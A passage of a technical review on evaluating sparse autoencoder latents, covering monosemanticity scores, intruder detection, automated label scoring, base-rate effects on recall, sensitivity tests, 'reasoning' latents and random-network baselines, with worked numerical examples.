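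In a toy network, where the features are known, researchers can measure monosemanticity directly. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) activates one feature at a time and computes

r = (strongest response to any feature) / (sum of the responses to all features)

and counts a neuron as monosemantic if r is above 0.999. In the earlier toy example, the French latent responds to French at 0.9 and to code and cookery not at all, so r = 1. The extra latent for French recipes, with the same bias of −0.1, responds at 0.4 to French alone and at 0.4 to cookery alone, so r = 0.5. With a bias of −0.6 it would fire only when both are present, and r would be zero, because the test never combines features.

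Sparsity, as measured by L0, is the number of active latents per input, whereas monosemanticity concerns the number of concepts per latent. An SAE with ten latents and an L0 of 1 is very sparse, but each latent has to cover about a tenth of everything in the data. Zhang and Wang point out that a dictionary can also be monosemantic without being sparse, since one with exactly one latent per concept could have thousands of latents active on one input.

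Monosemanticity is also different from being easy to describe. A latent that responds to things that are "red or round" has a short description but covers two concepts, while a latent for a particular rhythm of prose may have one meaning that few people could put into words.

The definition above doesn't require the network to use the latent. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues instead that a monosemantic unit must correspond to a single causally relevant variable in the network's computation, and that coherent firing is only inconclusive evidence of this. By that standard, none of the scores below measures monosemanticity, because they are all based on when a latent fires. The stricter standard makes sense if the goal is to learn what the network is computing, but it combines two claims that need different tests.

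### Three hard cases

Suppose a latent fires on red things and on round things. It is polysemantic if the set of concepts it is judged against lists "red" and "round" separately. Researchers have to fix this set in advance. If they could add "red or round" after seeing the results, the latent would count as monosemantic, but so would every other latent, because they could always define a concept as whatever makes a latent fire. A latent that fires on both mothers and fathers can still be monosemantic, because the set can contain "parent" as a single concept.

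A latent for sport is monosemantic if the set of concepts contains broad topics and polysemantic if it contains only individual sports. The ICML paper also requires that splitting the unit further does not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. "Sport" is detailed enough for sorting news articles by section, but not for explaining how a network distinguishes tennis from golf.

The third case is a latent that means different things at different activation strengths. For example, Bricken and colleagues' Arabic script latent is nearly monosemantic when only activations above a high threshold are counted, but not when the threshold is low. Such a change doesn't always mean the latent represents a second concept, since a latent for anger might respond weakly to irritation and strongly to rage.

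### The MonoSemanticity score

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a large network, so researchers usually measure how similar a latent's firing inputs are to one another. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, did this for SAEs trained on CLIP, a network that matches images with text. They used a second network, DINOv2, as an encoder that turns each test image into a vector, or embedding, with similar images getting similar vectors. Let sᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity of the embeddings of images i and j, and aᵢ the latent's activation on image i, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The MonoSemanticity score is

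MS = Σ aᵢaⱼsᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢaⱼ

where both sums run over all pairs of different images. It is the average similarity of two images, with more weight on pairs that both activate the latent strongly.

Suppose a latent fires on only three images in a large test set. Two show parrots, with activations of 1 and 0.8, and one shows a ruler, with an activation of 0.5.

| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
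| Both parrots | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| First parrot and ruler | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Second parrot and ruler | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Total | 1.7 | | 0.85 |

The score is 0.85/1.7 = 0.5. If the ruler activated the latent at only 0.1, the score would be 0.76.

The formula printed by Pach and colleagues divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. With 50,000 test images, that would give this latent a score of less than a billionth. The paper reports scores of up to 1.00, so its results must come from the version that divides by the total weight. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) states that the released code uses this version.

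Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgment by showing people the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units and asking which set looked more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 pairs, the majority choice agreed with MS 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the two scores were nearly equal and above 90% when they were far apart. This supports MS as a measure of how focused a latent's strongest activations are, but people never saw the images that activated it more weakly.

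A high MS makes it unlikely that a latent has several common triggers that look different to the encoder, but MS can easily miss a rare trigger. If a latent fires equally on 99 parrots and one ruler, only 2% of the pairs include the ruler, and the score falls from 0.90 to about 0.88. MS can also be low for a monosemantic latent. For example, a latent for danger might fire on snakes, cliffs and flames, which don't look alike.

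The score also depends heavily on the encoder used to measure similarity. CLIP's neurons, without an SAE, average 0.01 when similarity is measured with DINOv2 and 0.48 when it is measured with a version of CLIP. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that two images have an average similarity of 0.52 in CLIP's embedding space but 0.07 in that of DINOv3, a newer relative of DINOv2. A latent that fires equally on every image gets this average as its score, so an MS of 0.5 is no better than chance with CLIP but quite high with DINOv3.

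### How sparsity raises the score

In Pach and colleagues' experiments, mean MS fell from 0.37 with one active latent per image to 0.07 with 50. The SAE with one active latent explained only 31% of the variance, compared with 75% for the SAE with 50, so choosing between them by MS alone would mean accepting a very poor reconstruction.

*Beyond the Hard Budget* reports the same trend for three vision models. It also measures class purity, the share of a latent's firing images that belong to its most common class. This check uses human labels, but k affects it too. With 8,192 latents and k = 32, the average latent fires on 32/8,192 of the images, or 0.39%. Each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes makes up 0.1% of the images, so a latent that fires this often can have a purity of at most 0.1/0.39, or 26%. These are the results for one of the models, an image classifier:

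| k | Mean MS | Mean class purity | Highest purity at the average firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.35 | 24.4% | 25.6% |
| 64 | 0.24 | 12.7% | 12.8% |
| 128 | 0.16 | 6.5% | 6.4% |

When k doubles, the ceiling on purity halves, and purity falls by almost exactly the same factor. Average purity can exceed the ceiling because individual latents fire at different rates. The fall in purity isn't evidence that latents began to mix unrelated concepts, because a latent that went from firing on one breed of dog to firing on several would show the same fall.

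Benson and colleagues tested more directly how much of MS comes from sparsity. They trained SAEs on vectors that describe small areas of land, computed from satellite data. In one SAE, they fixed the decoder directions at random and trained only the encoder. On one of their two datasets, a latent that fired equally everywhere would score 0.26. The SAE with random directions averaged 0.44, and the fully trained SAEs averaged 0.46–0.47. Random directions therefore gave 83–87% of the trained SAEs' improvement over uniform firing on this dataset, and about 65% on the other. A sparse latent fires only on inputs that lie in roughly its own direction, and such inputs tend to be similar whether or not that direction is meaningful.

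Researchers can also train for the score itself. Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, turn it into a training objective. This is practical because the sum over pairs has a shortcut. If each eᵢ is an embedding of length 1, then

Σ aᵢaⱼsᵢⱼ = (‖Σ aᵢeᵢ‖² − Σ aᵢ²)/2

so one pass through the images is enough. After such training, a high MS shows that the training worked and is no longer independent evidence of monosemanticity. *Beyond the Hard Budget* has a milder form of this problem, because it chooses its penalty strengths by MS and measures similarity with the same encoder that its SAEs decompose. Its penalties also raised class purity at the same k, which is better evidence that they helped.

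### The Tversky score

Scores based on human labels, such as the Feature Monosemanticity Score in Härle, Friedrich and colleagues' *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (2025), don't depend on an encoder but cover only concepts that someone has labelled. In July 2026, Filus and Pokuciński proposed a score that needs neither labels nor an outside encoder. It describes each image by the set of latents that are active on it, counting a latent as active if it exceeds its mean activation in the training data. For two images with sets A and B, the Tversky index is

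|A ∩ B| / (|A ∩ B| + α|A \ B| + β|B \ A|)

where the numerator counts the latents they share, and the other two terms count those active on only one of them. The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed this kind of measure in 1977 as a model of how people judge similarity. Filus and Pokuciński set α and β to 1, which makes it the number of shared latents divided by the number active on either image. A latent's Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS) is the average of this index over up to 1,000 random pairs of images on which the latent is active.

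Suppose a "wings" latent is active on two images. The other active latents are "beak", "feathers" and "sky" on the first image, and "beak", "feathers" and "branch" on the second. The images share three of the five latents that are active on at least one of them, so the index is 0.6. If "wings" also fires on a picture of a desk, along with three latents that are not active on the first image, the index for that pair is 1/7, or about 0.14.

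This minimum is above zero because the latent being scored is always in both sets. With K active latents per image, it is 1/(2K − 1), which is 0.053 for K = 10 and 0.008 for K = 64. Sparsity therefore raises the minimum regardless of what the latents mean.

Filus and Pokuciński tested TMS on 54 SAEs, using three base models, both TopK and BatchTopK, three values of K (10, 32 and 64), and widths of two, four and eight times the size of the embedding. TopK SAEs with K = 10 scored clearly higher than those with larger K, while the BatchTopK scores were lower and closer together. The table shows how well TMS agreed with MS on individual latents. Its last two columns come from a deletion test, in which they trained a linear classifier on each SAE's latents, set the most important latent for a class to zero, and measured how much accuracy fell. They then correlated that fall with the SAE's mean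 score.

| Base model | Average similarity of two images | Correlation of TMS with MS | Accuracy loss and TMS | Accuracy loss and MS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.07 | 0.50–0.93 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| BLIP2 | 0.33 | 0.62–0.82 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| CLIP | 0.52 | 0.22–0.90 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Agreement between TMS and MS sometimes depended strongly on SAE width. For BatchTopK on DINOv3 with K = 10, the correlation fell from 0.87 in the narrowest SAE to 0.50 in the widest. Where the scores disagreed, TMS was sometimes clearly better. For example, one DINOv3 latent that responded to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food had a TMS of 0.05, while a somewhat more coherent latent had 0.12. MS ranked the two in the opposite order.

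The deletion test is weaker evidence than it looks, because K could produce much of the correlation even if TMS had nothing to do with meaning. A smaller K tends to raise TMS, and it also leaves each image with fewer active latents, so the classifier depends more on each one.

A high TMS makes it unlikely that a latent fires in several unrelated contexts, provided the other latents describe those contexts well. But the score can't separate concepts that usually occur together, such as wings and beaks. Duplicate latents inflate it, because they add to the overlap without adding a concept. A latent for the colour red would probably score poorly, since fire engines and strawberries have little else in common. Filus and Pokuciński acknowledge that co-activation can be misleading and suggest also checking how much the embeddings vary among the images that activate a latent.

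### Spotting the odd one out

For language models, the usual interpretability scores depend on a written label, so a low score can mean either an unclear latent or a bad label. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) avoids this with intruder detection. A judge sees five short excerpts with some words highlighted. Four excerpts activate the latent at about the same strength, and one doesn't activate it. The judge has to pick out that one, and would be right 20% of the time by guessing.

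Two researchers at EleutherAI judged 56 latents from SAEs with k = 32 on SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time for the strongest firings. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, so a language model can do most of the judging.

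A score near 100% shows that the latent's firings have something recognisable in common at each strength, but a polysemantic latent can also do well. Suppose a latent has two unrelated triggers that are equally common, and the judge recognises both. If the four excerpts all show one trigger, or two of each, the intruder stands out. If they split three to one, the judge has two odd ones to choose from and is right half the time. The expected score is

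1/8 + 3/8 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 75%

which is higher than the human average. If the second trigger accounts for only a tenth of firings, the expected score is 85%. If one trigger is always strong and the other always weak, the judge never sees them together and could score 100%.

Another version of the test can detect this last case. All five excerpts activate the latent, but one activates it at a different strength. If most latents were monosemantic and simply on or off, judges should do no better than chance. When one weak activation was mixed with four of the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B identified it 51% of the time, so Paulo and Belrose reject that description for most latents. But the model scored only about 13% when it had to find a strong activation among weak ones. If a latent's strength measured the degree of a single concept, the two tasks should be about equally hard, and Paulo and Belrose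 found no clear evidence of such latents.

Another test, which needs less compute, uses a small embedding model to check whether a firing excerpt is closer to other firing excerpts than to non-firing ones. It did only slightly better than chance for most firing strengths, and its correlation with human intruder scores was 0.48, compared with 0.84 for the language-model judge. The embedding describes the whole excerpt, so it may miss the single word that a latent responds to.

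Paulo and Belrose used only one value of k, so their results don't show how sparsity affects these tests. A lower k would probably raise the scores, because it removes many weak activations, which are the hardest to interpret.

A better average score may not make an SAE easier to interpret overall, because the average weights every latent equally. Zhang and Wang measured how much each latent contributes to the total activation on an input. The ten latents that fired most often contributed a median of 7.8% across SAEs, and over 30% in some. In GPT-2 small, sparser SAEs relied more on their dominant latents in 17 of 18 combinations of width and architecture. Across all the SAEs tested, dominant latents were generally harder to interpret. Lowering L0 could therefore improve the average score while increasing the share of activation that comes from latents that are harder to interpret.

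## Testing whether a latent's label is right

Intruder detection and similar tests can show that a latent's firings have something in common, but not what it is. Anyone who uses the latent relies on a short label, such as "deception", and even a monosemantic latent can have the wrong one. Because an SAE can have a million latents, researchers usually have language models write and score the labels.

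### How a language model writes a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical pipeline for labelling latents. They ran ten million tokens of web text through a language model and its SAE, and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they picked 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, marked the tokens it fired on, and listed how strongly it fired on each. They then gave the excerpts to Llama 3.1 70B, which wrote a short description of what the excerpts had in common. They estimated that labelling a million latents this way would cost $200.

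A label's accuracy depends heavily on which excerpts it is based on. For one latent, the excerpts where it fired most strongly led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, which predicted the latent's firing with 74% accuracy. Excerpts from the whole range of firing strengths also contained "buff" and "Buffy", and the label based on them reached 93%. For another latent, the strongest firings gave a clear label about food, with 89% accuracy. The wider sample gave a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, whose 54% accuracy was little better than guessing.

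Public labels are often based only on the examples that activate a latent most strongly. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) looked up 140 latents that it had linked to summary quality and found labels for 113 of them on Neuronpedia. One small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had written all 113 from top-activating examples, and few of the labels related to judging text. Either the labels miss what the latents respond to, or the latents respond to something that only correlates with quality.

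### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

To score a label, researchers give it to a second language model, the judge, together with text that the labelling model didn't see. The judge does a different task in each of the three main tests. The costs below are for 100,000 latents with Llama 70B as the judge, and the last column shows how well each score agreed with people's ratings of 81 labels.

| Test | What the judge has to say | Cost | Correlation with human ratings |
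|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How strongly the latent fires on each token | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Whether the latent fires anywhere in the excerpt | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens are ones on which the latent fires | $676 | 0.69 |

The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Detection and fuzzing are yes-or-no questions, usually with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

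A label can do well on one test and badly on another. The label "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 97% on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The judge could tell a marked link from marked ordinary words, but it couldn't predict which parts of the link the latent fired on. A label about verbs that link a subject to additional information scored 90% on fuzzing but 43% on detection. The judge recognized the right verbs when they were marked, but verbs like "is" also occur in many texts where the latent doesn't fire. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one test.

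A judge could also score well on fuzzing with a poor label, because the correct examples can be identified without it. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 latents. A simple rule that ignored the label separated correct from incorrect examples with 96.9% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the label. The position of the marks alone was enough for 90.5% accuracy. This doesn't prove that the language models used such a shortcut.

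Paulo and Belrose point out that written labels require extra choices of prompts and settings, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that such choices account for most of the variation in autointerp scores. Scores from different pipelines are therefore hard to compare. Even networks with random weights can score well, as the next section discusses.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

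Precision is the share of the latent's firings that fit the label, and recall is the share of cases fitting the label that make the latent fire. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the difference with a unit that fires on pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit fires on the dogs and the cat. Overlap is the number of images that both fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one.

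| Label | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Some researchers, including Oikarinen and colleagues, swap the two names because they treat the label as a prediction of when the unit fires. All figures here use the definitions above.

A latent's top-activating examples show neither the precision nor the recall of its label. They leave out cases where the latent doesn't fire, so if the examples all mention pets, the labels "pet" and "animal" fit equally well. They also leave out weak firings, which may fit the label much less often, as with Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent.

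Adding a few random texts to the test hardly helps. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) give the example of a neuron that fires on "2000" but not "2001" and is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". The simulation test they examined used five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. Random excerpts almost never contain "2001", so the label would probably get a perfect score despite a recall of 50%.

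They then tested labels that GPT-4 had written for 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. To measure recall, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences that fit each label and checked whether the neuron fired. To measure precision, they collected text on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether it fit the label. Recall averaged 64% and precision 50%. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Labels for SAE latents may do better, since neurons are often polysemantic.

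A quick way to catch a bad label is to write new text from it and check whether the latent activates. If a latent fires only on code for phone apps but is labeled "web development", text written from that label would rarely activate it. But this test measures only recall, so a label that is too narrow passes easily. If a unit responds to pets in general but is labeled "dogs", every new picture of a dog would still activate it.

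### How a score of 92.5% can hide a recall under 2%

Suppose a judge who reads a latent's label says "yes" to 90% of the tokens on which the latent fires, and to 5% of those on which it doesn't. On a test with equal numbers of each, the judge is right 92.5% of the time, which looks excellent. But suppose the latent fires on only 1 token in 1,000. In a million tokens of ordinary text, we would then expect:

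| | Latent fires | Latent is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label fits | 900 | 49,950 | 50,850 |
| Label doesn't fit | 100 | 949,050 | 949,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The label's precision is 90%, but the latent fires on only 900 of the 50,850 tokens that fit the label, so recall is 1.8%. If the label were "deception" and the judge's answers were right, the latent would miss 98% of deceptive tokens.

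Raising recall to 50% would require cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.09%, and the usual tests are far too small to measure a rate that low. Paulo and colleagues used 100 non-firing excerpts per latent, which is more than most people could run with simulation. Even if none of those 100 excerpts produced a false alarm, the true rate could still be 3%, which would mean a recall of about 3% for a latent that fires once per 1,000 tokens.

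The problem is less severe for detection, where the judge assesses whole excerpts. If the firings are evenly spread, about 3% of 32-token excerpts contain one, and the same judge would get a recall of 37%. The base rate therefore depends on whether the test counts tokens or excerpts, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing which.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on firing and non-firing cases, is bad at detecting overly broad labels for rare latents. If a perfect label for the 1-in-1,000 latent grew to cover twice as many tokens, balanced accuracy would fall only from 100% to 99.95%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, would fall from 1 to 0.67. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores this way on units whose correct labels they knew. They removed half of the cases from each label or added as many wrong ones, and checked whether the score dropped. Balanced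 accuracy dropped for only 54% of units when they added wrong cases. Five scores passed both checks, including F1, overlap and ordinary correlation. Correlation failed when they computed it on a mixture of top and random examples, as researchers often do for simulation.

*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) shows the effect of false alarms in practice. Paulo and Belrose trained a transcoder on Pythia-160M. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts a feed-forward block's output from the block's input. Theirs had 32,768 latents, and up to 32 could be active at a time. They then replaced its encoder with Llama 3 8B, which read each label and predicted whether the latent should fire. A false-alarm rate of 1% would have switched on about 330 latents instead of 32. The actual rate was around 20%, or more than 6,500 latents. Even after they rescaled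 the predictions so that each latent fired about as often as it should, Pythia predicted text about as badly as if they had set the block's output to zero.

More demanding tests include texts that don't activate the latent but are easy to confuse with texts that do. Delisle and Tan use texts that activate another latent with a similar decoder direction. They also use separate articles for writing and testing labels, and have two language models test each other's labels. Easily confused texts can show that a label is too vague to tell two latents apart, but they don't measure recall on ordinary text, where such texts are much rarer. To measure that, an auditor would need to take a large random sample of text, have a judge pick out the passages that fit the label, and count how many activate the latent.

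### Whether the latent fires on similar text

When a latent fails to fire on text that fits its label, either the label is too broad or the latent is unreliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested latents without using labels. For each latent, they collected 15 excerpts on which it fired, including the ten on which it fired most strongly, and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar texts. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

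The main test used an SAE from Gemma Scope with about a million latents and an L0 of 107. Of 1,347 latents with autointerp scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Some of the 82 may have scored low by chance, since each latent was tested on only ten texts. If every latent had a true sensitivity of 0.8, we would expect about 44 to score 0.5 or less, but almost none to score 0.2 or less. So at least a few latents with high-scoring labels are unreliable. Feature absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity.

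The generated texts seem to have been fair tests. Human raters, who didn't know where each text came from, called 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. A few texts began with the words that should have activated the latent, which may have given the model too little context.

Sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs, averaging 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85–0.87 with a million. Matryoshka SAEs showed the same trend. At a fixed width, SAEs with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity. These averages are probably too optimistic, because Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired very rarely or often stopped firing when the text was shortened. These exclusions removed 51% of latents from the narrowest of these SAEs and 79% from the widest.

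High sensitivity doesn't show that a label has high recall. The imaginary "deception" latent that fires only on confessions in detective novels could have 100% sensitivity, because the new texts would all be such confessions too.

### Paraphrases and the TopK cutoff

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether latents stay active when a text is reworded but keeps its meaning. GPT-4o paraphrased short web texts, and the researchers checked the paraphrases by hand. They averaged GPT-2's activations over each text, ran the averages through TopK SAEs, and counted how many latents active on the original were also active on the paraphrase.

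The SAEs were trained with three widths and three values of k. For rare latents, defined as those firing on 0.5–5% of activations, average sensitivity fell from 64.5% at k = 32 to 59.1% at k = 64 and 49.7% at k = 128. Width made almost no difference. Latents that fired on at least half of activations nearly always still fired when the text was paraphrased.

TopK keeps only the k latents with the highest scores, so a small change in scores can turn off a weakly firing latent. Suppose k = 2 and three latents have scores of 5, 3.1 and 3.0. If a paraphrase changes these to 5, 3.0 and 3.1, the third latent replaces the second, although the activation has hardly changed. Huang, Jiang and colleagues divided active latents into eight equal groups by how far their scores were above the cutoff. In the group closest to the cutoff, 94% were inactive after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% in the group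 farthest from it.

These results don't necessarily mean that a lower k makes latents more reliable. With the same encoder, raising k only lets in more latents, so it can't cause one to drop out. But it can add many weak firings, which are easy to dislodge and so bring down the average. This would also explain why Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend, since they started mostly from each latent's strongest firings. An auditor could avoid fragile firings by ignoring weak ones, without changing k.

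The team's repair, pairwise rank stabilization, adds a term to the training loss for each latent i that is active on the original text:

λ · max(0, 0.01 − (aᵢ − B))

Here aᵢ is the latent's score on the paraphrase, and B is a smooth average of the eight scores just below the cutoff. The term is zero if the latent beats these rivals by at least 0.01, and otherwise training pushes its score up relative to theirs. With λ = 0.004, the sensitivity of rare latents changed as follows:

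| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, texts used to choose the settings | 58.5% | 70.7% |
| GPT-2, new texts | 46.7% | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 92.9% | 94.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 64.7% | 63.9% |

On GPT-2, reconstruction error rose by about 1%. A simpler alternative, which forced a wider gap at the cutoff, quadrupled the error and made rare latents less sensitive.

Much of the improvement may come from latents that fire more consistently whatever the text says. In one comparison on GPT-2, the share of active latents that stayed active under the correct paraphrase rose from 69.0% to 75.5%, but the gap between that share and the share that stayed active under a mismatched paraphrase grew by only one percentage point, from 23.8 to 24.8. The tests also use averages over whole texts, whereas people normally interpret latents token by token. They leave out latents as rare as the one in the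 base-rate example.

### Latents labelled "reasoning"

Abstract labels are the hardest to test because abstract behaviours usually occur alongside characteristic words. To find "reasoning" latents, researchers often compare text containing step-by-step reasoning with ordinary text and pick the latents whose activity differs most. But reasoning text also contains many phrases like "wait" and "let's break this down", so a latent that responds only to these phrases would be picked too.

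Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that sparsity favours latents that detect a cue accompanying reasoning rather than the reasoning itself. Suppose reasoning always adds a cue of strength 1 along one direction, plus a varied part that is equally strong overall but spread over 100 other directions, at about 0.1 each. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.4 removes anything weaker than 0.2 and reduces everything else by 0.2, so the cue survives at 0.8 and most of the varied part disappears. This example assumes that the dictionary has only those 101 directions. A real SAE could learn a latent for a common combination of them, so the argument is only a reason for suspicion.

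Their experiments, first published in January 2026, covered 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, they took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from web text. For each latent, they inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate it into ordinary text, for example three single words or one three-word phrase. Between 45% and 90% of the latents showed at least a small rise in activity. For the main models, 23–66% showed a large rise. The small effects are less convincing because the researchers tried several ways of inserting tokens and kept the strongest result for each latent.

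Latents that did not respond went on to a second test. Gemini 3 Pro looked at each latent's top examples, guessed what the latent detected and tried to produce two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that activated the latent to more than half of its maximum. The other was a paraphrase of a reasoning text that kept the reasoning but pushed activation below 5% of the maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each. It judged none of the 248 latents to be a genuine reasoning feature, with high confidence in 236 cases. Many responded to openings such as "I need to figure out" or "We are given".

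Some latents can meet these thresholds. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent probably would, since nearly all its strong firings are on Arabic. But the verdicts depend on Gemini's paraphrases preserving the reasoning, and a deliberate search for counterexamples doesn't show how common they are. A latent with 95% precision and recall could fail such a search and still be a useful detector, though it would be wrong to say that it fires if and only if the model is reasoning.

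The weaker claim that these latents can help distinguish reasoning text from web text still holds. Ma and colleagues don't rule out that reasoning is spread over many latents, or that some latents mix it with typical phrases. An auditor could test a "deception" latent in the same way, using honest text full of words like "lie" and "trick" and deceptive text that contains none of them.

Researchers still use the label. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (August 2026) calls one latent a "Reasoning Monitor". When the team suppressed the latents they considered critical to reasoning, the model also used far less mathematical notation and almost stopped putting its final answers in boxes. They conclude that the latents encode both reasoning and formatting, but the result would be much the same if the latents represented only the style of a written maths solution.

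## Random baselines and the reliability of benchmarks

A good interpretability score shows that an SAE has learned something only if an untrained SAE or network scores clearly worse. If a trained SAE scores 0.90 and one with random weights scores 0.88, the 0.90 mostly reflects what the two have in common, such as sparsity and a huge dictionary. In Benson and colleagues' satellite experiment, for example, random decoder directions alone produced most of the improvement in the MonoSemanticity score.

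Researchers can build a random baseline by training an ordinary SAE on a language model with random weights, which tests whether a score depends on anything the language model has learned. They can also keep the trained language model and randomize parts of the SAE. With either baseline, they also need to know how much the score varies by chance.

Reproducibility scores need a baseline too. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares the similarity of SAEs trained from different seeds with that of random dictionaries. With limited compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between SAEs was still within 1.5% of the random value.

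### Language models with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random ones. The first was the model before training. For the second, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix. The third was the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. They also ran a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

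Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 latents from each SAE and took the fuzzing test. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Explained variance was also similar for trained and random networks. The smallest models showed a larger gap in interpretability, which agrees with an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues on one-layer networks. The loss recovered metric was not useful for the comparison because a random language model predicts text very poorly with or without the SAE.

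The control suggests that random networks score so well because they represent each word consistently. A random network gives the word "serendipity" the same meaningless embedding each time, and later layers transform it consistently, so an SAE can assign a latent to that word. The label "the word 'serendipity'" is then correct, and the judge gives it a high score. In the control, nothing about the word stays the same between occurrences, so there is nothing to label. A high score therefore shows that the latent has a consistent relationship with the text, but not that the language model learned the concept.

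Heap and colleagues expected latents from trained networks to be more abstract, so they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t, over its top examples. A latent that fires only on "the" has an entropy H of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks, but in random networks it was usually lower and didn't rise, which suggests that most latents in random networks represent one or a few tokens.

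Entropy can't replace the interpretability score, because the control's latents had high entropy throughout but meant nothing. It can also fail to show that a latent depends on context. A latent that fires on "bank" only when the text is about money has zero entropy, even though the network must have used the surrounding words. Heap and colleagues suggest using entropy as a rough indicator alongside other scores. Stability across seeds may distinguish trained networks from random ones better, since most of the stable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 disappeared when its weights were random.

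An SAE may be able to reconstruct a random network's activations from so few latents because text is already sparse and random layers preserve this. Multiplying a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, by any matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same sparse coefficients along new directions. Random networks may also create sparsity. When Heap and colleagues fed Gaussian noise into a small random network, the outputs were almost as easy to encode sparsely as the outputs from sparse inputs. They leave open which effect matters more.

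### Searching for 3,200 known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the SAE instead. They began with synthetic data, where they could check the learned directions against the true ones. Each artificial activation had 100 dimensions and was a sum of about 20 features, drawn from 3,200 random directions. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so their width and sparsity matched the data. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was more than 0.8.

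In the first version, every feature was equally common. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained 67% of the variance but recovered only three features each.

That version, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, may be close to impossible for any SAE with an ordinary encoder. The obvious way to detect a feature is to measure the activation along its direction. In 100 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so 20 active features of strength 1 add noise of about √20 × 0.1 = 0.45 to every reading. Around 40 of the 3,180 absent features would then have readings above 1 by chance, twice the number of features that are present. The same calculation for Gemma 2 2B, with 2,304 dimensions and 160 of 73,728 features active, gives about five absent features with readings above 1. Korznikov and colleagues copied the 32-to-1 ratio of latents to dimensions that researchers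 use in practice, but features interfere much more in 100 dimensions than in 2,304.

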